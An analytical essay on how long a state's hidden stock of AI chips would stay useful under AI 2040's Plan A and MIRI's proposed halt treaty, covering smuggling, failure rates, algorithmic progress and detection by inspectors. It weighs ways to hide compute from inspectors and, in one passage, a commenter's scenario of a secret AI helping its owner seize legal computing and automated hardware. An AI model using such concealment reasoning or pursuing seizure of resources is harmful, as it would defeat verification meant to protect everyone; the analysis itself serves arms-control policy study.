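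The Chinese government, however, turned down most of the H200s that Washington was willing to license, even though Chinese developers were short of computing power. Lohn says it wanted to promote domestic suppliers and may also have feared dependence on technology that the United States could cut off in a crisis. It was willing to have fewer good chips in the short term to build an industry that could make them for many years.

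### Repeated purchases and the chance of detection

Each new purchase involves sellers, shipping records and payments, any of which can expose the buyer. The risk grows with each order, though more slowly if a supplier that has deceived inspectors once can easily do so again. But when such a supplier is caught, its records can reveal its earlier deliveries. Epoch AI assumed a higher detection rate for chips than for some other illegal trades partly for this reason.

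Megaspeed's history shows how long the authorities can take to act on a suspicion. The US Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, the year after it was founded. In June 2025 Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list and investigators made on-site checks, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Yet Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November 2026 the treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

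Treaty inspectors would face the same problem if governments valued good relations more than enforcement. Late discovery might still be more useful under a treaty than under export controls. The United States can punish a smuggler but has no right to enter a Chinese data centre and remove the chips. A treaty could give inspectors that right, and discovering an old delivery would then help them find chips still in use.

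Domestic production removes many of these opportunities. A chip that SMIC makes for Huawei crosses no border, and no foreign company has a record of the sale. In early 2025 SMIC's most advanced chips came from one plant in Shanghai, where only about 20 per cent of the large Ascend dies were fully functional. CSIS calculated that if the plant reached its target of 50,000 wafers a month and made only Ascend dies, it would produce 800,000 good dies a month. At that rate, the plant would match Huawei's entire stock of dies from TSMC in two and a half months. SMIC also has to make chips for phones and other products, so its actual output of Ascend dies would be much lower.

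Whether this helps a cheater depends on who may enter the plant. American investigators can't, so they must infer production from purchases of memory and machines. Inspectors under an agreement could count the chips as they left the production line, and one known plant is easier to watch than dozens of resellers. The state could regain the advantage by building another plant in secret, but it would need hundreds of specialised machines, a large supply of electricity and engineers who already work for known companies.

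### Equipment as the longer-lasting hoard

Two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, bought American chip-making machines that they never used. They had told the suppliers they would make only less advanced chips, so the purchases were legal at the time. One of CSIS's sources described their strategy as "buy everything you can, while you can". At the end of 2024 they agreed to sell the spare machines to SMIC, which also received equipment from a Huawei factory. By early 2025 the machines SMIC wanted had arrived.

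SMIC had been short of these tools, which etch silicon, deposit thin layers on it and check the results. With them, it expected to increase its advanced production from about 20,000 wafers a month to 50,000 by the end of 2025. The idle machines resemble the Soviet Union's reserve factories for biological weapons, though SiEn and Pensun held only part of what a production line needs. The machines also kept their value in storage better than finished chips would have, because SMIC's shortage made them more useful.

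Equipment matters so much because it lets a state keep making chips. A hidden plant that makes 100,000 chips a year can produce a million in ten years, and the state can improve the design as it learns. A state that hides only 100,000 finished chips will have at most that many ten years later.

Under MIRI's draft treaty to halt the development of more advanced AI, member states could normally expect approval to buy AI chips from one another, but there is no such presumption for chip-making equipment. The notes on If Anyone Builds It explain that chips usually last only a few years, so a sale has a fairly short effect, whereas a factory can produce chips for many years. They warn in particular about a country that joins the treaty, builds up its own chip industry and then withdraws.

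Chipmaking equipment also becomes obsolete as competitors improve theirs. SMIC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2021, a year after Nvidia had used a process of the same class at TSMC. Nvidia has since moved to better processes. The most advanced production requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and export controls have kept out of China. CSIS expects Chinese manufacturers to stay at 7 nanometres, or at an imperfect version of the next step, for many years. A hidden 7-nanometre plant would fall steadily further behind the frontier, but it could keep adding to a stock of chips for a fixed task as long as its owner could supply it with memory and spare parts.

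## A hidden cluster while legal computing keeps growing: the AI 2040 proposal

A hidden stock of chips falls behind fastest when everyone else is allowed to keep building. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, describes an agreement that would allow legal building to continue. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit research group best known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario about an uncontrolled race between AI developers. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to monitor nearly all AI chips jointly and to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. *AI 2040* calls this Plan A and recommends it, but does not predict that it will happen. The secret Chinese project it describes is a hypothetical case in a model.

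The group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its development until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It also expects any agreement to break down eventually, as many arms control treaties have. Plan A therefore lets computing grow under supervision, so that both countries get what they want before the agreement fails.

### How the agreement would work

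The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the monitoring would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would order the few companies that design or make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors to the factories. They would trace existing chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Each country would then move its chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect.

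Alexander expects it to take one or two years to develop the technology for monitoring what those data centres do. Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras at once, as Scher and Thiergart point out, but only if governments let them into the buildings.

The agreement limits what companies may train but lets the number of chips grow. After an initial pause, larger-scale training resumes in January 2030 under a ceiling on AI capability, which both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling near the level of the best human experts for several years, while people and AI systems work on making more capable AI safe. Companies must publish their AI research throughout. Each country keeps the ability to destroy the other's data centres if the agreement fails.

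### The secret Chinese project

AI 2040 estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. For the rest, it assumes the worst case, in which China hides 1.5 per cent of its own computing power and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can.

In the online discussion of the scenario, an AI Futures Project author put the hidden cluster at about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 per cent of the roughly 200 million the world would have at the start of 2029. Roughly half of the world's total would go to AI research and development, so the secret project would have about one two-hundredth of the compute that everyone else used for that purpose.

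If 500,000 H100-equivalents are 1.5 per cent of China's computing power, China would have about 33 million, or a sixth of the world's 2029 total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a smaller recent share, with about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 ending up in China. If China had 10 per cent of the 2029 total, it could hide 300,000 H100-equivalents at the same 1.5 per cent rate.

Tracing 98.5 per cent of the chips would be difficult. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute into China by the end of 2025, which is already 2 per cent of 33 million. Some of those chips will have failed by 2029, and many are probably in commercial data centres that inspectors could visit. But inspectors would have to find most of them, plus whatever smugglers have brought in since, without reliable sales records.

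### How much slower would it be?

The secret project is slow mainly because it has little compute. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) gives a best guess that a developer with a tenth of the compute would take six times as long to get through an intelligence explosion, the period of very fast progress after AI systems take over most AI research. The 80 per cent range is 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown is less than tenfold because the developer keeps its existing models and methods and can run its most promising experiments first.

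Larsen, who is one of the scenario's authors, gives this figure for a tenfold cut. If each further tenfold cut has the same effect, the slowdown for any cut is:

**slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ of the cut in compute)**

By this formula, a 200-fold cut would slow the work by a factor of about 60. If a tenfold cut slows work by a factor of 3.5 or 8 instead of 6, the result is about 18 or 120. Work that would take a year with full resources would therefore take the hidden project decades, though a formula for a tenfold cut may not hold for one this large.

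According to Alexander, AI 2040 estimates that the hidden project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is less time than the formula suggests. A reader worked out from the scenario that the project would reach superintelligence in about 2044. Without an agreement, the reader noted, the leading developers would have got there in 2031, so why should the secret project need more than ten years for one year's work? An author answered with the compute figures given above. The project could also learn from research published elsewhere, which probably explains the shorter estimate.

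The legal developers build superintelligence in 2040, so the reader's date of 2044 gives them a lead of only four years. A covert project that began in 2030 would also finish in 2040 if it took ten years instead of fourteen, which would require it to be only 1.4 times as fast. Larsen's estimates vary by more than that, since his central estimate for a single tenfold cut differs from the lower end of his range by a factor of 1.7. He writes that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

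### How quickly the hidden share shrinks

Hidden chips lose their share of the world's computing power in two ways. Some of them fail, and legal owners add more. After *t* years the share is:

**hidden share = starting share × (1 − attrition)^*t* ÷ (legal growth factor)^*t***

If 5 per cent of the hidden chips fail each year, slightly more than service records suggest, and legal computing doubles each year, then after five years 77 per cent of the hidden chips still work, but the legal total is 32 times as large. The hidden share falls from 0.25 per cent to 0.25 × 0.77 ÷ 32, or about 0.006 per cent. Growth in legal computing accounts for nearly all of this fall, since the share would still drop to 0.008 per cent if no chips failed.

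The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Legal growth each year | Share after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.16% | 0.06% | 0.025% |
| 2 times | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.006% |
| 2.5 times | 0.10% | 0.014% | 0.002% |

The last row is closest to the present rate. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. These sales add to the total stock, which will eventually grow at the same rate if sales growth stays steady. Epoch AI also found that total capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year it measured.

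AI 2040's figure of 200 million H100-equivalents is cautious. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, which implies a total of roughly 22 million. That total would have to grow by a factor of about 2.1 a year to reach 200 million three years later. If it grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would reach about 340 million, and a hidden cluster of 500,000 would start with 0.15 per cent of the world's total instead of 0.25 per cent.

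Counting operations may also understate how far an old cluster falls behind. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as fast as computing capacity. Running agents depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as on chip speed. If a secret project wanted to run thousands of AI researchers, its share of the world's capacity for agents would shrink at this faster rate, from 0.25 to about 0.05 per cent in one year.

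Growth this fast could not continue for long without more efficient chips. Five doublings from 200 million would bring the world to 6.4 billion H100-equivalents. If these were all actual H100s, they would draw about 9 terawatts, including their servers and cooling, which is more than twice the world's average electricity production. By then, legal owners would have to be running far more efficient chips than a hoarder that had bought nothing new.

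### Diverting new chips

A cheater could try to keep its share by taking new chips from the legal supply. Replacing only the chips that fail would take 25,000 H100-equivalents in the first year. Keeping 0.25 per cent of a total that doubles each year would take 525,000 in the first year and 8.4 million in the fifth. Keeping that share would always require about 0.26 per cent of the world's new chips, but a smuggler would have to move a rapidly growing quantity past the auditors in the factories.

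Legal growth also helps the cheater by increasing the amount of compute that can go unverified. A commenter on the scenario quotes its verification target as 99.99 per cent confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9 per cent of the compute. If China kept a sixth of the world's total, the unverified 0.1 per cent would be about 33,000 H100-equivalents at the start, much less than the 500,000 in the original hoard. After five doublings of China's legal compute, it would be about 1.1 million, while only 387,000 of the hoarded chips would still work.

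If inspectors' percentage error stays the same as legal compute grows, the amount of compute they leave unverified grows too. Each year the original hoard matters less and diversion from legal data centres could matter more. Fast legal growth therefore gives a determined cheater a reason to shift from a single stockpile to covert procurement, unless inspectors become more accurate as the total grows.

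### What the same chips can do in absolute terms

A cluster with a tiny share of the world's compute can still be dangerous. At 40 per cent utilisation, 500,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about six days. Better methods would then let the surviving chips train more capable models every year. Compared with what the cluster could do at the start, its capacity changes by:

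**change in capacity = (1 − attrition)^*t* × (algorithmic progress)^*t***

If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, and 5 per cent of the chips fail each year, the cluster can do about 190 times as much after five years. It can then train a model that would have needed 190 times its original number of chips with the methods available at the start. If the yearly factor is only 1.3, the gain is about threefold.

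Chip failures have little effect on this result. One reader, who believed that most GPUs break after about five years of use, thought failures would badly hurt a project that could not buy replacements. If 5 per cent failed each year, 244,000 of the 500,000 chips would still work after fourteen years, and progress in methods of just over 5 per cent a year would be enough to make up for the loss.

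Measured progress has been much faster than 1.3 times a year. Ho and colleagues put models and benchmarks on a single scale so that they could compare models tested on different benchmarks. They estimate progress of about sixfold a year, which is higher than most earlier estimates, though they describe it as broadly consistent with them. At that rate, the hidden cluster could do about 6,000 times as much after five years. But the estimate comes from a period when developers had growing amounts of compute for experiments and strong commercial reasons to find better methods, and Plan A would change both conditions.

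The next table shows how much depends on the rate. It assumes that a dangerous model needs 1,000 times the hidden cluster's starting capacity, a number chosen only for illustration, and that each year carries an independent 10 per cent risk of discovery:

| Algorithmic progress each year | Gain after 5 years | Time to reach 1,000 times | Chance of staying hidden until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3 times | 33 years | 3% |
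| 1.7 times | 12 times | 14 years | 23% |
| 3 times | 190 times | 6.6 years | 50% |
| 6 times | 6,000 times | 4 years | 66% |

Slower progress helps twice over, since the project needs more time and other countries get more chances to find it.

Better methods do not change the hidden share if everyone has them. If legal developers and the secret project both become three times as efficient each year, their relative positions depend only on their chips. If the project's efficiency only doubles each year, it falls behind by a further factor of nearly eight over five years. The same cluster can therefore lose relative value while its threshold value grows.

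### Does a shrinking share make the cluster harmless?

Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, argued in the discussion that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A. Legal developers would have far more compute and could use it for defence, for example by fixing software flaws before a hidden model could exploit them.

This defence is weaker while the ceiling on capability is in force. Legal developers own enormous computing power but have agreed not to train the strongest models it could produce, and the secret project ignores that ceiling. As long as the ceiling stays near the level of the best human experts, the project has to exceed a fixed level of capability, so its growing absolute capacity matters more than its falling share of computing power. Its rivals could raise the ceiling quickly, but only after they discovered the project.

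A commenter also objected that a secret AI more capable than any legal one might help its owner seize part of the legal computing and use it with the robots and drones of a highly automated economy. In a world with few advanced chips, the secret AI would have to build all of that first, and others would probably notice. On this view, legal growth leaves the hidden cluster with a smaller share of all computing but gives it more to capture. The argument assumes that the secret project can get ahead, which AI 2040 considers unlikely before 2040.

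Legal developers could also give the cheater better models to copy. The covert project could steal a finished model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, instead of training its own model from scratch. It could also distil a legal model by training its own on the legal model's answers. Larsen lists both as open problems. In the scenario, the two countries become confident by January 2030 that they can prevent theft. He says that without this confidence they could stay paused for longer, but would eventually have to agree on whether prevention was possible.

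### Public research and the cheater

Plan A requires companies to publish their AI research, but not their models' weights, so that governments and outside experts can see what developers are doing. The published research also gives the secret project most new methods without spies or experiments of its own.

One critic wanted the opposite policy, with security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. He feared that researchers would publish a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centres would then be of little use.

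AI 2040 replies that publication should slow research, because a company that has to give its discoveries to competitors earns less from them and has less reason to pay for them. Most progress is meant to come from larger training runs instead. A hidden cluster can copy a published method, but it would still lack a rival's million additional chips. AI 2040 does expect some new methods, partly as a side effect of AI safety research, and includes them in its model.

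The incentive may be weaker than hoped. Another commenter pointed out that the company that discovers a method still benefits from using it first. Researchers also like to publish, and a company that lets them may find it easier to recruit. When someone raised that argument with Romeo Dean, a co-author, on a podcast, he reportedly found it compelling and agreed that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation.

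Regulation might not slow progress enough. One sceptic doubted that a small agency could slow it by more than a factor of two if it had to judge every foreign paper while handling complaints about bias and the environment. If methods would otherwise improve threefold a year, halving the pace would reduce this to about 1.7 times, and the hidden cluster would gain twelvefold in five years. To reduce yearly improvement from 3 times to 1.3, regulators would have to slow progress by a factor of about four, or nearly seven if it started at Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate.

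Keeping research secret also has a weakness as a safeguard against a government that cheats. In the critic's version, Chinese officials would work in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, so both governments would learn of any breakthrough. Another participant noted that these two governments are the most able to build large secret clusters. Secrecy would mainly keep new methods from smaller countries, companies and criminals.

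How much the cheater gains also depends on whether published methods work on its hardware. Researchers measure a method's value as a compute-equivalent gain, where a gain of 2 means developers can get the same result with half the compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that leading companies regularly find many small gains of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2 and very occasionally one of about 10. Five gains of 1.2 multiply to about 2.5, so a steady supply of small discoveries can matter as much as a rare large one.

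That analysis tested the suspicion that many important methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. It tried known improvements on a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, with about 165 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion. One supporter of Plan A estimated that about 90 per cent of progress depends on scale. If that is right, a laboratory with a few hundred chips would gain little from the published papers.

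A hidden cluster of 500,000 H100s would be two and a half times as large as the biggest AI cluster operating in early 2025, so almost any method that worked for the leading developers then would work for the cheater. A method's dependence on scale would keep it from the cheater only if it needed even larger runs. More methods would need runs that large as legal computing grew, which supports AI 2040's preference for progress through scale.

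### Electricity and detection

Large clusters are easier to find than data or algorithms because they need buildings, power and cooling. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives this as one of the main reasons to base verification on compute. The figures below show how much power the hidden cluster would need with chips of different ages, at twice each chip's maximum to allow for cooling and the rest of the server:

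| Chips used | Number for 500,000 H100-equivalents | Total power |
|---|---|---|
| A100, announced in 2020 | 1,585,000 | 1,270 megawatts |
| H100, announced in 2022 | 500,000 | 700 megawatts |
| B200, announced in 2024 | 220,000 | 440 megawatts |
| A 2028 design, if efficiency keeps improving at the same rate | – | about 150 megawatts |

A cluster of H100s would thus use most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. The owner could split the cluster among many smaller sites, but would then need fast connections between them and would have to tell more people the secret.

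The saving from replacing old chips would keep growing. Computing power per watt grew by about 30 per cent a year from the A100 to the B200. After five more years at this rate, new chips could do the same work with about a quarter of the electricity. But the cheater would have to get the new chips past the auditors, and if it kept the old ones, it would permanently need a large amount of power.

Better methods could also shrink the site. Suppose that in 2029 a forbidden model needs all 500,000 H100s for several months. If methods improve threefold a year, five years later the same job needs only about 2,100 chips and 3 megawatts. The owner could switch off the rest and keep them as spares. If methods improve by 1.3 times a year, the job still needs about 135,000 chips and 190 megawatts, which is much harder to conceal.

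Alexander thinks one of the main dangers of waiting too long is that a university-sized computer will become able to train a dangerous AI. Countries could then no longer check an agreement by tracking chips, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines. He expects this to take a few decades if governments take some cheap steps to slow the trend. At threefold progress a year it could happen much sooner, and by then it would hardly matter whether the hidden chips were old.

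Legal growth could make electricity use a less useful clue to a hidden cluster. In a country building many data centres, one more large power connection would attract less attention. Inspectors would have to check each large consumer against the list of licensed sites instead of looking for unusual demand.

AI 2040 also expects people to reveal the secret project. One author wrote that by 2040 both countries would be very confident that no such project existed, thanks to lie detectors and methods that let inspectors check a computer's work without seeing private data. Reliable lie detectors do not exist yet. Another author put the chance of developing them at about two-thirds if AI stayed at the level of top human experts, and said that Plan A did not depend on them.

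Even without such technology, AI 2040 argues that other countries would very probably discover a project of this size, though it says so with less confidence. This is plausible because the project would last so long. If the risk of discovery were 5 per cent each year, the project would have a 49 per cent chance of staying hidden for fourteen years. At 20 per cent each year, the chance would be only 4 per cent. However, the annual risk would probably fall over time, because a cluster that buys no more chips leaves inspectors little to follow except its electricity use and its staff.

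## A hidden cluster after AI development is halted: the MIRI proposal

If governments halted AI development instead of letting it grow under supervision, a hidden stock of chips would keep much more of its value. MIRI's technical governance team proposed such a halt in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the full text of an agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would last until people could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The team acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. The only evidence on how states would cheat is therefore the draft and data about chips.

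### Limits on training, chips and research

The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a third of the 3 × 10^24 DeepSeek used for V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models, but further training of any model would be limited to 10^23 operations.

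Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to register it and keep it where inspectors can visit. Very few individuals own that many chips. The team estimates that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the upper training limit.

The team later found a gap in this rule. A cheater could spread thousands of chips over small sites, each below the limit, and train one model across all of them over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. A cheater would then need almost twice as much money and five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit every site in a network of tens of thousands.

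Chip factories would stay open. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and the United States and China could cap yearly production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth. However, the agreement would restrict research on more powerful or efficient AI chips, better ways to manufacture them, and better training methods. One reason for the chip research limits is that a secret data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide.

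### Chips that nobody overtakes

In AI 2040, a hidden cluster's share of the world's computing power shrinks mainly because everyone else keeps adding newer chips. Under MIRI's agreement, the best chip on sale in the tenth year would be much the same as in the first. If legal computing power grew by 5 per cent a year, it would be 1.6 times as large after ten years, and a hidden stock that lost no chips would keep 61 per cent of its original share. The stock would keep only 0.1 per cent if legal computing power doubled every year.

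The share would also matter less. Legal owners could not use their chips for training above the limit, so a secret project would compete with the models that existed when the agreement began. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in three days. Surpassing the best existing models might require 10^26 or more, which would take the same chips at least 290 days. But that target would not change, so a project that took five years would end up about as far ahead of everyone else as one that took one year.

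A halt would therefore remove most relative obsolescence and leave attrition as the main threat to the stock. Scher and colleagues make the related point that inspectors must trace old chips as well as new ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

Software support for old chips would probably last longer too, since Nvidia would have less reason to drop them from CUDA if it had no new designs to add.

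### How many chips would escape

Inspectors would start with the largest clusters, monitoring all those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 might take two years to find, although the agreement gives states only 120 days to register them. The team accepts that working in stages could give states more chances to hide chips.

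In a post published the day after the agreement, MIRI estimated that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would still escape monitoring, a range its author called "my guess". Owners might hide chips before the agreement begins. They might also buy and adapt many gaming processors, though inspectors would probably notice. MIRI argued that the number of unmonitored chips would then fall, because chips burn out and inspectors would keep finding more of them.

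Public data don't rule out a larger number. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is about twice the top of MIRI's range, but inspectors would have sales records and legal powers that outside researchers lack.

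Chips at a single large site would be harder to hide than the same number scattered across many sites. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be hard to hide.

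MIRI's figure covers all the chips inspectors would miss, including those held by companies and smugglers, so one government's secret project would probably have only some of them. But the guess is a year old. If the world's total grows 2.5-fold in a year and inspectors miss the same percentage, the top of the range rises to 1.25 million.

The argument that the number of hidden chips would fall works best if the chips are scattered. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding any given hiding place. If the chips are spread across hundreds of places, about 35 per cent of them will still be hidden after ten years. If they are all in one place, there is about a 35 per cent chance that inspectors will have found none of them, in which case only chip failures will have reduced the stock.

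### How long the missed chips would last

MIRI says it knows of no good estimates of how long chips take to burn out. The agreement's notes give only a few years, which could mean the time until a chip fails or until its owner replaces it. The difference matters a great deal over ten years. If the failure rate is constant, the surviving share after *t* years is:

**surviving share = (1 − attrition)^*t*, or e^(−hazard × *t*)**

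A hazard rate applies continuously to the chips still working, so at a constant hazard of 0.3 a year, about 26 per cent of the chips working at the start of a year fail by its end.

| Failure rate | Left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Left of 500,000 chips after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 98% | 95% | 90% | 476,000 |
| 4% a year | 82% | 66% | 44% | 332,000 |
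| 9% a year | 62% | 39% | 15% | 195,000 |
| Hazard of 0.3 a year | 22% | 5% | 0.2% | 25,000 |

The two lowest rates have the best support. The lowest is close to the rate for A100s on Delta, and 4 per cent is Titan's average. Meta's Llama 3 run would give about 9 per cent if every GPU and memory fault had been permanent, and the last row uses the doubtful figure from *GATE*.

If *GATE*'s figure were right, governments could expect nearly all of the hidden stock to fail during a ten-year halt. At 0.5 per cent, the stock would last longer than most governments stay in power, so they would have to find it rather than wait for it to fail.

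The size of the original stock matters as much as the failure rate. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 7,900 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 operations in one year. The next table shows how long it would take for a stock to fall below that number, starting from each end of MIRI's range:

| Failure rate | Starting with 10,000 | Starting with 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 46 years | more than 800 years |
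| 4% a year | 6 years | about 100 years |
| 9% a year | 2.5 years | 44 years |
| Hazard of 0.3 a year | 9 months | 14 years |

The longest times are unrealistic because electronics eventually fail faster as they age. A hidden stock could lose almost no chips for years and then begin to fail quickly, as happened on Titan. Still, the right-hand column shows that if inspectors missed 500,000 chips held by one state, waiting for them to break would be a poor plan even at the highest failure rate.

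The agreement would produce better data on chip failure. Owners would have to treat a broken chip as a working one until officials certified its destruction, so the coalition would soon have failure records for a very large number of chips. But these records would come from well-run data centres, and hidden chips might fail sooner if they were poorly cooled, or later if they were rarely switched on.

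### Spare parts and light use

A hoarder could slow its losses by repairing chips. The part that failed on Titan was a resistor on the card, and a skilled technician can replace many such parts. Fans, cables and power supplies are ordinary products that factories would go on making. A dead processor or a failed stack of high-bandwidth memory is much harder to fix, but the owner could use the rest of the card for spares. If a hoarder could repair half of its failed chips, annual attrition of 9 per cent would drop to 4.5 per cent, and 63 per cent of the stock would still work after ten years instead of 39 per cent.

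To cut off the outside supply of such parts, the agreement would ban salvaging or reselling components from broken chips without permission. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy up broken chips and watch the repair trade. These measures would not stop a hoarder from taking parts from its own hidden machines.

Running the chips less often might also make them last longer. If chips wear out only while they run, and 9 per cent fail for each year of running time, then 79 per cent of chips that run a quarter of the time will survive ten years. The site would also need less electricity. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so running a quarter of them at a time would take about 33. They point out that some aircraft carriers' reactors produce more than this, so a government might be able to power the site off the public grid.

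The assumption about wear favours the hoarder, since Titan's defective cards failed even when idle if the power was on. Light use also slows the work, so a job that would take five years at full speed would take twenty at quarter speed. If the risk of discovery were 10 per cent a year, the chance of staying hidden until the end would fall from 59 to 12 per cent. In a race, the delay would also let rivals pull ahead, but under a halt its main drawback would be the risk of discovery.

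### Should governments dismantle chip-making?

One participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario wanted to go further than MIRI. The participant proposed that the United States, its allies and China destroy many of their GPUs, their chip factories and the machines needed to build new ones. They would also break up the teams that run this industry so that the knowledge would be lost. If the agreement later collapsed, the participant expected that rebuilding the industry and training advanced models again would take 10 to 20 years.

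Scher and colleagues considered a similar plan and agreed that it could add a decade or more to the time a state would need to break out. They rejected it because they think inspectors can track chips well enough and because people would lose the benefits of existing AI models.

Kokotajlo thought dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but he did not think the answer was obvious either way. He thought 100,000 hidden GPUs would matter little under Plan A but might give a secret project a decisive advantage if nobody else had advanced chips. In his hypothetical, talks about restarting AI have stalled by 2040. The secret project has made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research.

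The participant replied that GPUs probably mostly break after about five years of use and that the project could not replace them. They put the chance that spies would expose the project at more than 70 per cent, and thought other countries would then very likely bomb it. They thought the United States and China would not try, because both would know this and would also be afraid of AI, and that nobody else could hide 100,000 GPUs.

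The five-year claim does not fit the service records, even those from Titan, which had defective cards. Five years is closer to the period over which cloud companies spread the cost of their chips, which may be the source of the claim. Even if GPUs lasted five years on average, a constant failure rate would leave about 14,000 of the 100,000 working after ten years.

As under Plan A, better methods could also make up for the losses. Kokotajlo's 10- to 100-fold gain over ten years is a yearly improvement of only 1.3 to 1.6 times, far below the threefold rate that MIRI's team uses for recent progress. The table shows what the surviving chips could do after ten years, compared with all 100,000 at the start:

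| Failure rate | GPUs left | Methods 10 times as efficient | Methods 100 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 95,000 | 9.5 times as much | 95 times |
| 9% a year | 39,000 | 3.9 times | 39 times |
| Hazard of 0.3 a year | 5,000 | half as much | 5 times |

The project falls behind its starting point only if chips fail at the highest rate and methods improve at the slower rate. A hoarder might not need new processors, which it could not buy once the factories were gone.

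The argument about spying is stronger, though 70 per cent is one person's estimate and covers no stated period. If it covers ten years, the chance of detection is about 11 per cent a year, and the project has a 30 per cent chance of staying secret throughout. That is a high chance of failure for an agreement meant to prevent human extinction. Dismantling might improve the odds of detection, because a hidden site could no longer blend in among thousands of legal data centres.

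Another participant doubted that fear of AI would prevent cheating, because each power could gain an advantage by building a more capable AI than the agreement allowed. If both thought AI very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit and then have the same reason to break it. The participant who had proposed dismantling replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them. There is reason for caution, though, since Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme shortly after the United States ended its own.

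Kokotajlo's worry about the value of hidden chips therefore still holds, even though chips wear out. The case for dismantling depends on other countries finding the project and acting in time. They would have to use sanctions or force, because without chips they could not build a rival AI for a decade or more. MIRI's agreement avoids that weakness by keeping legal chips in monitored data centres, but those chips would shorten the time a member state needs to break out.

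### What does not wear out

Unlike chips, a model's weights can last as long as someone keeps a copy of the file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes 1,000 gigabytes. It would fit on an ordinary disk. It would also fit in the combined memory of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's agreement would leave unregistered, so its owner could run it on them. A state could hide copies in many places at almost no cost, and inspectors could not find them by looking for heat or electricity use.

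Developers have already released the weights of many powerful models. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement could stop people from using them, so their proposed agreement would only limit further training. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10^23 operations in seven hours and then keep training. One critic of AI 2040 feared that new methods could make openly released models dangerous without anyone training a new one from scratch.

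If a model that can do AI research already exists when the agreement begins, a cheater with a copy can run it on hidden chips instead of training its own model. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that governments should halt development before such models exist, because afterwards inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. In 2025 they judged that existing models could not yet contribute much to creating superintelligence, but models have improved a great deal since.

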